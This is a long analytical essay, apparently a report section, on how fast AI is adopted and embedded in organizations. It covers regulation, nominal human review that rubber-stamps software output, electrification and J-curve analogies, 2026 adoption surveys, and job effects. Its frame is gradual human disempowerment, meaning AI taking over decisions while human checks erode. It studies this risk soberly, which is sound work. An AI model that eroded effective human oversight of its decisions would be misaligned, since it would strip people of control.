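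Deregulation by one authority also doesn't remove the other barriers. An FDA waiver doesn't require an insurer to cover the product or a state to license it. Companies don't always want fewer rules, either. Friedman told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig," which suggests that clear rules could bring generative AI into regulated medicine faster than vague ones.

This reply works for the next few years but less well for the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many limits on AI are external to it, so an AI system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. That is true of a statute, but legislators respond to what AI can do. A ban on a system that clearly outperforms doctors would be harder to defend than a ban on one that only matches them.

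### Does a required human still decide?

A rule can also stay in force after it stops protecting people's influence. For example, the law may require a human decision, but the person employed to make it may approve whatever the software proposes without exercising any judgment.

This has already happened with quite simple software. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a ProPublica investigation, describes a system that the health insurer Cigna used to flag mismatches between diagnoses and tests. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches, rejecting more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payments to doctors.

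Reviewers who do examine a case can still defer too much to AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right in 20 percent of cases and very experienced ones in 46 percent. The experiment was small, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their ratings.

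Some laws allow professionals to follow software's advice without checking it. US law exempts certain software that advises clinicians from device regulation if, among other conditions, the software lets them independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption doesn't require anyone to show that clinicians do this review.

Defenders of human review can answer that courts and legislators can look at how a decision was made as well as who signed it. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank employee's formal approval doesn't exempt such a decision from the rules. Penalties like the one in *Mata* also give people a reason to read what they sign. The mammography results suggest that expertise helps, although even the most experienced readers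 were wrong more than half the time when the AI was. For effective review, an institution would need to give experienced staff enough time, and perhaps have them record a judgment before they see the AI's. That would use up much of the labor the AI was supposed to save.

Requiring an official's signature preserves some of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even if the official signs without really reviewing the decision. An agency that can't lawfully deny a claim without an official's approval still needs officials, who could refuse to sign. But it needs them only because the statute requires their approval, and no longer to do the work, so a legislature could end this leverage simply by amending the statute.

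## Why organizations take years to change around a new technology

Most businesses need no official approval to use AI. A furniture maker can subscribe to a leading model today and start using it tomorrow. Economists who study earlier technologies would still expect the furniture maker to take years to benefit much, because the large gains usually come after an organization has rebuilt its work around the technology. Their standard example is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David made the example famous in 1990, when other economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity.

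### Electric motors in steam-age factories

In a nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove all the machines. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), the whole network turned all day even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory. Machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done.

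Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used it to run machinery in 1883. Early adopters mostly replaced the steam engine with electric motors and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill now drew its power from a dam upriver, but the weavers' work was much the same as before.

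Many factories then moved to "group drive," in which each motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. The big change came with "unit drive," which gave every machine its own motor. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that without heavy overhead shafts, companies could put up lighter, single-story buildings and place the machines in the order of the work. Materials moved through the plant faster, and managers could rearrange one department without stopping the others.

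Electricity supplied just over half of the power in American factories in 1919, but productivity had grown slowly until then. For about three decades, manufacturing output per unit of labor and capital had grown by less than 1 percent a year. Over the next ten years, as electricity's share of factory power rose to nearly 80 percent, this measure grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. According to Devine's article, output per hour of work rose 12 percent between 1909 and 1919 and 72 percent between 1919 and 1929.

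Slow reorganization was only one cause of the delay in electrifying factories. Many old plants still worked, and replacing them wasn't profitable. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. Then mass immigration from Europe ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to the general price level, than they had been a decade earlier. When Narayanan and Kapoor cite electrification, they stress the redesign of factories. David and Wright agree that the redesign was essential, but the other causes they describe make electrification a less reliable guide to AI, since a company adopting AI rarely has to write off a building designed for belt-driven machinery.

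Reorganizing around electricity also made factories more dependent on their workers. A disruption in one place could now upset the whole flow of production, so employers placed more value on reliable people who would stay. Unit drive also gave individual workers more discretion. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, these changes strengthened implicit alignment. Reorganizing around AI could easily weaken it. In *Power and Prediction*, a set of slides based on work with the economists Agrawal and Gans, Goldfarb (2022) points out that AI separates prediction from the rest of a decision, which "can change who has the power over the decision." A loan officer used to estimate the risk and also decide whether to take it. Once software makes the estimate, the bank can move the decision to headquarters.

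### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) offers an account of why productivity figures disappoint at first when firms adopt a general purpose technology. Such technologies spread through most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. To use one well, a firm has to design new processes, retrain people and often change what it sells. Accountants record the cost of this work but rarely record the value it creates, because a better way of working doesn't appear on a balance sheet.

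A hypothetical firm has 100 employees and sales of $10 million a year. For two years, 20 of them stop making goods and instead redesign the work around AI. In the third year they return to making goods, and with the new process each employee produces 10 percent more than at the start.

| Period | Employees making goods | Sales | Sales per employee | Sales plus the value of the redesign work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
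| Before | 100 | $10 million | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Years 1 and 2 | 80 | $8 million a year | $80,000 | $10 million a year |
| Year 3 onward | 100 | $11 million a year | $110,000 | $11 million a year |

Measured productivity falls by 20 percent and then rises by 37.5 percent, but both figures are misleading because they leave out the asset the firm builds in the first two years. The table values that asset at the $4 million of sales the firm gives up to build it. From the third year, part of the apparent efficiency gain is a return on this unrecorded investment. The firm recovers its lost sales only at the end of year 6, so an impatient owner who looked at the accounts in year 2 might well cancel the project.

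For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the size of the error. In simplified form, with one kind of investment:

true productivity growth − measured growth = h × s × (g_I − g_K)

Here h is the hidden investment per dollar of recorded investment in the technology, s is that recorded investment as a share of output, and g_I and g_K are the growth rates of the investment and the capital stock. Suppose h = 4, s = 1 percent, investment is growing by 30 percent a year and the capital stock by 10 percent. Official figures then understate productivity growth by 0.8 percentage points a year. If investment growth later slows to 5 percent while the stock grows by 15 percent, they overstate it by 0.4 points. The error disappears when the two rates are equal.

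Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the value of assets missing from firms' books by comparing the firms' stock market value with their recorded assets. An earlier study they cite found that investors valued a dollar of computer equipment at up to about $12, presumably because of the training and new processes that came with it. In the version of their paper published in 2021, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that counting such assets for computer hardware and software would put US productivity at the end of 2017 15.9 percent above the official level. The effects of AI were still small at that time. The method can overstate these assets, because a monopoly or a stock market bubble also raises a firm's value above that of its recorded assets.

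If the J-curve is right, firms could hand work and authority to AI well before productivity statistics improve, so those statistics would be a late sign of gradual disempowerment.

### What happened in factories that adopted AI

The original J-curve is mainly about measurement, but McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* that the early losses are also real. They worked with the US Census Bureau on surveys covering tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses in 2017 and 2021. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use were 1.33 percent less productive, after adjustment for many other differences between them. A second method, meant to isolate cause and effect, estimated a loss of roughly 44 percent. That figure applies only to businesses whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had people with the right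 skills, and McElheran and colleagues don't consider it typical of well-prepared firms.

Half-finished goods piled up at plants that adopted AI. The plants bought more industrial robots, and many cut workers. Older plants lost the most productivity. About half of their loss was associated with dropping structured, lean-style management practices that had made them more productive. In effect, they gave up a working system before the new one was ready. "AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran told MIT Sloan, adding that the friction is greatest at established firms.

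The early adopters that survived did better later. Between 2017 and 2021, labor productivity at younger plants grew about 2 percent more for each standard deviation of additional AI use. After the first cuts, each additional standard deviation was also associated with 0.8 percent growth in employment across firms of all ages, while employment in the sector as a whole fell by 1.5 percent. These results are reassuring about the AI of that period, but it was mostly software for prediction and recognition, and the surveys predate ChatGPT. The performance data end in 2022 and don't show when each plant adopted AI, so they can't be used to date the turning point, though some plants evidently reached it within years rather than decades.

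*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), by the same research team, reports that only 22.8 percent of plants used any AI in 2021. Managers most often blamed cost or the lack of a suitable use, then a shortage of expertise. Plants with cloud computing, predictive analytics and structured management of production were more likely to use AI, but plants that were already more productive were not. The team concludes that a lack of organizational readiness is a key barrier.

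### Tacit knowledge, bottlenecks and coordination

Much of an organization's knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without having written it down. A purchasing clerk may know which supplier's delivery dates to distrust and which foreman will accept a substitute part. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can't absorb such knowledge by reading documents. As with self-driving cars, developers have to improve a system through real use, and for complex tasks they may have to do so separately in each organization. Private data make it harder to learn from many organizations at once. If a hospital is unwilling or legally unable to share its patients' records, what a system learns there does not help the next hospital. AI that could learn unwritten knowledge on the job would weaken this barrier.

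AI may also speed up a step that accounts for little of the delay. Suppose a building permit takes 40 working days, of which an official spends four reading the application and writing the decision. The other 36 go to a site visit, the fire department's opinion and the period for neighbors to object. An AI system that did the official's part instantly would shorten the process by only 10 percent. Speeding up a step can never save more than that step's share of the total time, a rule computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Goldfarb concludes that the transformational gains come from redesigning whole systems rather than from better tools for single steps. The city might still replace the official to save a salary, even if the process became only slightly faster.

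*Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) studies AT&T, which wanted to automate the job of telephone operator and took most of a century to do it. Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began replacing its operators only in the late 1910s and needed decades more to finish. Operators had once made up more than half of its workforce, and nearly every other part of the business had developed around them, so AT&T had to adapt both the machines and its own organization before it could replace them. The case supports the view that barriers to adoption delay automation rather than prevent it, since AT&T depended on its operators for decades but eventually did without them.

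AT&T could order its own departments to change, but many changes require separate organizations to move together. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* treats such coordination as much less predictable than the habits of individual users. Its example is air traffic control. An airline can't modernize the system alone, because a replacement has to work with every aircraft, control tower and neighboring control center, and engineers have to install it without stopping traffic. Airlines have little reason to buy new transmitters before ground stations can use the signal, and the stations are of little use until most planes carry transmitters.

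In 2010 the US Federal Aviation Administration broke one such deadlock by requiring aircraft in most busy airspace to broadcast their satellite-derived position by 2020. The change took almost ten years, even though a single regulator could order everyone to make it. Companies that want their AI systems to place orders or settle claims with one another face a milder version of the problem, but they usually have no regulator to set a deadline.

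### Two centuries of adoption lags

Electrification might have been unusually slow. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimated that a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. An earlier version of the paper put this lag at 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, so the average is a poor guide to any particular technology. Newer technologies were adopted faster, and this acceleration ran through the whole two centuries studied, starting long before digital technology. According to a summary reposted by the Foresight Institute, a technology invented ten years later than another had a lag 4.3 years shorter on average.

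Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, updated the estimates using 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag was 51 years for the telephone, 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. Some fairly recent technologies that depend on heavy equipment still had long lags, with 37 years for electric cars and 56 for solar power.

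AI's adoption lag should be very short, because most users reach it through the internet and devices they already own. But an adoption lag measures when a technology arrives, not how deeply people use it. The mobile figures count the people who live within reach of a network, and a telephone company can extend its network without any of them changing how they work. An American factory used an electric motor about a year after electric power went on sale, but the productivity surge came almost four decades later. For older technologies, Fink and colleagues find that developing countries have closed much of the gap in arrival times while falling further behind in intensity of use. Faster arrival is therefore weak evidence of faster institutional integration, which would be necessary for people to lose influence quickly.

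### New firms in place of old ones

This argument assumes that existing organizations have to change, but in a market, new firms can replace them. A company founded this year can design its work around AI from the start, with no old procedures to dismantle and no departments built around existing staff. If such companies take customers from older ones fast enough, the pace of adoption depends far more on how quickly firms enter and leave the market than on how quickly incumbents learn.

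Historical evidence supports this objection. *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector in the 1990s* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2006) found that virtually all of the decade's growth in retail labor productivity came from more productive new stores replacing much less productive ones that closed. Stores that stayed open barely improved. But many of the new stores belonged to large national chains, so an established company can also change by building new facilities. Firms did something similar in the 1920s, when a favorable investment climate let them build fully electrified plants.

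The evidence on AI is consistent with this but thin. In McElheran and colleagues' study, young firms coped with AI better than old ones, particularly startups with growth-oriented strategies. But these young firms were manufacturers that used some AI, and few of them can have been built around it. Large firms also have an advantage, because they can spread the cost of developing an AI system over more output. Surveys in many countries find that large firms adopt AI earlier than small ones.

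Some companies built around AI have grown very quickly. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, said in November 2025 that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion, with just over 300 employees. But Anysphere sells to programmers, many of whom work for established companies, so its growth is more a sign that incumbents are adopting AI than that they are being replaced. Success stories also leave out the similar firms that failed. A better test of the objection would be whether insurers, law firms or manufacturers built around AI are taking a large share of their markets from older rivals.

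New firms will probably find some markets much easier to enter than others. An online design agency needs little more than customers, whereas a bank needs capital and a charter, and a hospital needs buildings, licensed staff and contracts with insurers. Even in retail, where almost anyone may open a shop, the restructuring took a decade. Where entry is easy, the slowness of existing organizations could be much less reassuring. In the model D = q × a × d, an existing firm that reorganizes raises adoption and delegation gradually, and its staff can object along the way. A new firm built around AI can start with both near their maximum, and its staff have no earlier roles to defend.

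New organizations rarely replace government ones, because an entrepreneur can't found a rival tax office, court or army. Ministries would have to change from within or buy services from new contractors. Private employers might therefore stop needing most people well before the state reorganized itself. The state would then still have human officials but draw most of its revenue from firms that employed hardly anyone, much like the rentier states that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

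## How widely and how deeply AI is used at work in 2026

Electrification and the telephone exchange are only analogies for AI, but since 2023 government statisticians and economists have also measured AI use directly by surveying businesses and workers. Their figures for 2026 range from a few percent to nearly 90 percent, depending on what they count.

### Use by businesses

The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), published in October, surveyed 3,503 businesses by telephone between January 7 and April 21. Thirty-two percent used at least one AI technology, according to *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026). A year earlier, the figure was 16 percent, and Technopolis, a research firm that worked on that first wave, reported that 80 percent of businesses neither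 used AI nor planned to. By 2026 that share had fallen to 62 percent, mainly because fewer businesses considered AI irrelevant to them.

Most of this use was light. Businesses favored simple tools, particularly for generating text, and 81 percent of those using or planning to use AI named administration as a purpose. Only 14 percent of businesses considered AI highly or critically important to their operations. Half of adopters reported modest productivity gains. Costs fell for 24 percent of adopters, rose for 9 percent, and did not immediately change for 64 percent.

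Among businesses that had adopted AI, 67 percent said a barrier was limited skills, expertise or understanding of what AI is useful for. Among those that didn't use AI, 65 percent cited the lack of a clear business case or a proven return, which could have two explanations. A firm that sees no business case may have judged correctly that current AI can't do its work, in which case capability is the limit. It may also not know what current AI can do, in which case the limit is uptake.

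In a separate survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), the share of businesses with at least ten employees that used AI rose from about 12 percent in late 2023 to about 35 percent in June 2026. But the average adopter used only 1.6 kinds of AI technology, up from 1.4, and 10 percent of adopters said they used AI extensively. Forty-one percent of businesses reported no barriers to adoption in the previous three months, and few mentioned regulation. This fits the pattern in medicine and law, where rules restrict high-stakes uses but mostly not office work.

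Senior executives report much wider use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-nine percent of firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but for only 1.5 hours on average.

The US Census Bureau puts adoption far lower. Every two weeks it surveys about 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million. Until late 2025 it asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks, and about 10 percent said yes. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording was not aimed at simple tasks such as drafting emails. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the figure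 rose to about 17 percent without any comparable change in what businesses were doing.

Under the new wording, use rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to the series tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Census Bureau then changed the wording again, following an executive order, and now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)," as Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The change seems to have confused few people, since the next two readings were 24.2 and 25.0 percent. Firms with 250 or more employees lead by a wide margin, at 40.7 percent in Willison's averages.

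Payment records avoid the problem of question wording. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites an index from the payments company Ramp, in which 55.9 percent of American businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The index covers more than 85,000 businesses, but they are Ramp's customers, who may be quicker than most to adopt new software. It also misses free tools and counts subscriptions that nobody uses. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* uses payments by 4.6 million small firms and counts a firm as an adopter if it has ever paid for AI, so cancellations don't lower its adoption figure.

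### Hours and tasks

The share of working time spent using AI is a better guide to dependence on it than the share of workers who use it. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports on repeated, nationally representative surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64. In August 2026, 40.5 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but they used it in only 5.3 percent of the whole workforce's hours. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, the average user spends roughly five hours of a 40-hour week with AI. By the workers' own estimates, AI saved 2.1 percent of all hours, or about 50 minutes a week averaged over the whole workforce.

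These numbers have not risen steadily. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports 45.2 percent of workers and 6.3 percent of hours for May 2026, both higher than in August. The low August reading may be noise. Over a longer period, time saved rose from 1.6 percent of hours in early 2025 to 2.2 percent in early 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

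*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same survey to look at individual tasks and calls adoption "widespread but shallow." According to the St. Louis Fed's summary (2026), in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. That share reaches half in only 40 percent of occupations and for fewer than 3 percent of job tasks.

The Census Bureau's supplementary survey from the winter of 2025–26 also asked whether AI assists employees or replaces them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Bureau working paper, reports that 66 percent of firms using AI used it only to help with tasks. According to the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), 10 percent of firms using AI said in the survey that it performed a task an employee used to do. Of those, 7.1 percent said AI had taken over "a large number" of tasks,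 up from 2.4 percent two years earlier. Since about 18 percent of all firms used AI, it had taken over a large number of employee tasks at only about 13 firms in every 10,000.

Sixty-four percent of adopters had changed nothing about their business to use AI. Fifteen percent had built new workflows, the kind of reorganization that let factories benefit from electric motors in the 1920s.

### Effects on jobs

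Few employers think AI has changed how many people they employ. In the Census supplement, 95.7 percent reported no effect over the previous six months, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and cuts. Around nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment over the previous three years, and about as many reported no effect on productivity. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. American employees, asked the same question, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. Both groups answered before most of the past year's advances in AI.

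Payroll records are more worrying for young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data from the American payroll company ADP. From late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline followed ChatGPT's release, but also a rise in interest rates and the end of a hiring boom at technology companies. The study controlled for shocks that hit whole firms, though a firm facing high interest rates might well cut its junior hiring first.

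Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to administrative records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or recorded hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Their data end in 2024 and mostly cover people who already had jobs. Both studies could be right, because a company can stop hiring beginners without changing its current employees' pay or hours. If it hires experienced people instead, its managers can also truthfully report that total employment hasn't changed.

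When AI replaces people, it is usually part of a larger change in how the firm works. In *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, Etheridge and Morais analyzed a survey of nearly 700 small and medium-sized British firms from early 2026. Over half used AI, but only about one in ten had a bespoke system built around its own operations. Roughly a fifth of the firms with bespoke systems said that AI had led them to reduce staff, compared with 3 percent of those using only generic tools such as ChatGPT. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a similar result for the United States. Firms that used AI in more business functions and invested more in it were more likely to report job cuts, while use by individual workers had no significant link to cuts after controlling for those two factors. These are correlations, and a firm that already planned to shrink might buy a bespoke system for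 that reason. Still, they suggest that how far a firm has built AI into its operations is a better indicator of replacement than whether its workers have chatbot accounts.

### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement between estimates of AI adoption comes from comparing firms with workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares three American surveys from late 2025. About 18 percent of firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78 percent of the workforce worked at firms that used AI. Large firms explain part of this. Those with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of workers. If 80 percent of these large firms and 20 percent of all others used AI, only about 20 percent of firms would use it, but about 54 percent of workers would have an employer that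 did.

Allen considers such differences in sampling and units the most likely main cause of the spread. But when the Census Bureau's later working paper weighted the Bureau's own figure by employment, it rose only from 18 to 32 percent. That is less than a quarter of the way to 78, so most of the gap must have other causes. The Bureau asks about the previous two weeks, and about a tenth of its respondents say they don't know. The 78 percent comes from senior executives, who have a broader view of their firms but, as Allen notes, may also feel pressure to report that they use AI.

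The word "regularly" can cover very different levels of use. Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026) reports a survey by the accounting-software company Intuit in which 88 percent of small British businesses used AI regularly. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports another 2026 survey, of 1,320 micro and small British businesses, in which 21 percent used it regularly. Only 6 percent had embedded AI in daily work across the business. Intuit sells AI features to small businesses, so its higher figure deserves more suspicion.

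Other contradictions nearly disappear when the figures are calculated on the same base. Half of British adopters reported higher productivity, while 89 percent of executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study reported no effect. But only 32 percent of British businesses had adopted AI, so half of adopters is 16 percent of all British businesses, which is not far from the 11 percent of executives who reported some effect.

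### A year of rising capability

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests whether AI can complete freelance projects that clients paid for. Its 240 projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, had taken professionals an average of about 29 hours each. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

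| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| British businesses using AI | 16% (early 2025) | 32% (early 2026) |
| American businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 17.3% (November 2025) | 25.0% (November 2026) |
| American workers using generative AI for work | 40.7% (November 2025) | 40.5% (August 2026) |
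| American work hours saved by generative AI | 2.0% (late 2025) | 2.1% (August 2026) |

Use of AI hasn't risen in proportion to what the best models can do. The score on this test rose more than sixteenfold, while most measures of use rose by half or less. That ratio exaggerates the contrast because the score started close to zero, but its gain of 39 percentage points is still far larger than the 8-point rise in use among American businesses.

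Comparing people who have access to the same AI gives better evidence that uptake matters in its own right. Bick and colleagues found large differences in use among workers doing very similar work. Use also differs between countries that can buy mostly the same models. Early in 2026, 43 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with about 36 percent in Britain and smaller shares in France, Germany and Italy. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) attribute an important share of these gaps to differences in workers and firms. They also find that adoption is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage employees to use AI.

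But the table doesn't prove that adoption is the binding constraint. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, so no business could have been using it at the time of the surveys. An agent that fails on 59 percent of projects also needs a competent person to check every project, so much of the labor remains. For many employers, reliability may still be the problem. The index also excludes work that requires talking with clients or working in a team, so even a perfect score would leave out much of what employees do.

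Yes-or-no questions about AI use are also poor at detecting how work changes as AI improves. A design studio that used a chatbot to polish emails in 2025 and an agent to produce whole animations in 2026 counts as one adopter in both years. The flat figures for hours saved are more informative, though they depend on workers' guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI.

In the Census series, American businesses' use of AI rose by 2.2 percentage points between mid-November 2025 and early May 2026, then by 5.5 points over the next six months. Better models may have persuaded firms that had found earlier ones disappointing, which would suggest that capability affects uptake. Falling prices, or managers hearing about AI from one another, could also have produced the acceleration.

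### Is this slow or fast?

Some economists consider the spread of AI remarkably fast. According to the *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. Business use of AI in Britain doubled in a year. Workers are also using AI for more of their hours. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor played down a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, because this amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. By August 2026, the share had risen to 5.3 percent in the same series of surveys.

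Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that "deployment is not diffusion" still applies to most of these numbers. The comparison with personal computers mainly measures how fast the tool became available, since offices can use chatbots on computers they already own. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk published in the newsletter How to Think About Technology, describes adoption so far as "totally normal, and boring even." On this account, hype prompts people to experiment, early adopters show others what is possible, and most people wait until a tool's usefulness is obvious and well understood.

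*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* discusses "What 2026 looks like," a 2021 essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Narayanan and Kapoor describe its predictions about the technology as eerily accurate but say it mostly got the direction of the social effects wrong, which Kokotajlo conceded.

The two sides are largely measuring different things. First use of AI has spread fast by historical standards, but organizations have barely begun to rebuild around it, and nearly two thirds of American adopters have changed nothing. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on the rebuilding, so the current figures suggest that gradual disempowerment through ordinary workplaces is at an early stage at most. They are much weaker evidence that it will stay there, because a firm whose staff already use AI every day has fewer steps left before rebuilding around it than one that has never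 tried it.

### Who makes the decisions

None of these surveys measures how much decision-making authority has passed from people to AI. In the model D = q × a × d, they measure parts of a but hardly measure d, the share of AI's output that stands without an effective human check. The British government's report includes a section on human input and oversight, but a manager who says that staff review AI's work may not know how carefully they read it.

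Hours of AI use can fall while AI takes over more decisions. For example, a lender might have ten loan officers who each spend four hours a week consulting an AI system about applications. The lender might then let the system approve or refuse 80 percent of applications by itself and keep two officers to handle the difficult cases without it. In a survey of workers, hours spent with AI would fall from 40 a week to zero, though AI would now make most of the lender's decisions on applications. In a survey of firms, the lender would count as an AI user both before and after the change.

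Measuring d would require records of individual decisions that show whether a person or an AI system proposed each one, how long a reviewer spent on it, and how often reviewers overturned the proposal. ProPublica's reporters used similar internal records to show how quickly doctors at the insurer Cigna signed claim denials. No statistical agency collects such records across the economy.

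## Whether more capable AI overcomes the barriers to its own adoption

The 2026 surveys describe the adoption of AI that still needs someone to choose the task, supply the background and check the result. AI that could learn a job the way a new employee does might spread much faster, because employers already know how to take on employees. In that case, the slow adoption of today's tools would be a poor guide to how quickly their successors will be adopted.

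### The drop-in remote worker

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, compared the chatbots of the time to a smart new hire five minutes into the job. They hadn't read the company's documents or talked to colleagues, could think only briefly about a problem, and couldn't operate a computer. Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to remove these limits within a few years and produce a "drop-in remote worker," an AI system that reads its employer's files, uses the same programs as everyone else and works on a project for weeks. It could do any job that a person can do from home, so the employer would have to redesign little.

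Aschenbrenner inferred from this that AI's economic effects could jump after years of looking modest. Building weaker AI into a business takes tedious custom work, and much of that work might be unfinished when the drop-in worker arrives. Companies would then skip the intermediate stage.

According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the debate, earlier technologies required employers to restructure jobs, but AI might adapt itself to the job and might need to learn each one only once. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that Google could one day make a million copies of AI equivalents of its star engineers, including their judgment and tacit knowledge.

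Miessler thinks the drop-in worker is already here. In *I Think AGI Just Happened*, Miessler is 85 percent sure that Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that companies can install and treat as a knowledge worker, amounts to AGI. Miessler had always expected AGI to come from a product rather than a better model. But this is an impression of a new product, and Miessler does not measure what companies do with it.

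### Alexander's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor

The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander disputed the idea of a speed limit in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Alexander's main objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, whereas the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads.

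A doctor can start using a chatbot just by opening it, whereas a hospital that wanted to use a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire specialists and train its doctors. Alexander cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use by legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. On this account, hospitals and courts never modernized their old prediction software because a more general technology bypassed it.

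These figures count any use at all. Alexander and his colleagues often ask the AI to check a treatment plan for problems, but the doctor still makes the decision. In the model D = q × a × d, that raises adoption (a) but not delegation (d). In response to a similar point about hours of use, Alexander notes that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it has changed retail. A single session with a chatbot could likewise settle an important policy. He concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, where companies may have to build robots and refit factories.

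### Limits outside the machine

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving, but they argue that a better design can't remove limits outside the AI system. For example, a new model doesn't make a city council vote sooner. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that the limits *should* lie outside the system. This makes their view partly a recommendation, and people could choose to give up these limits.

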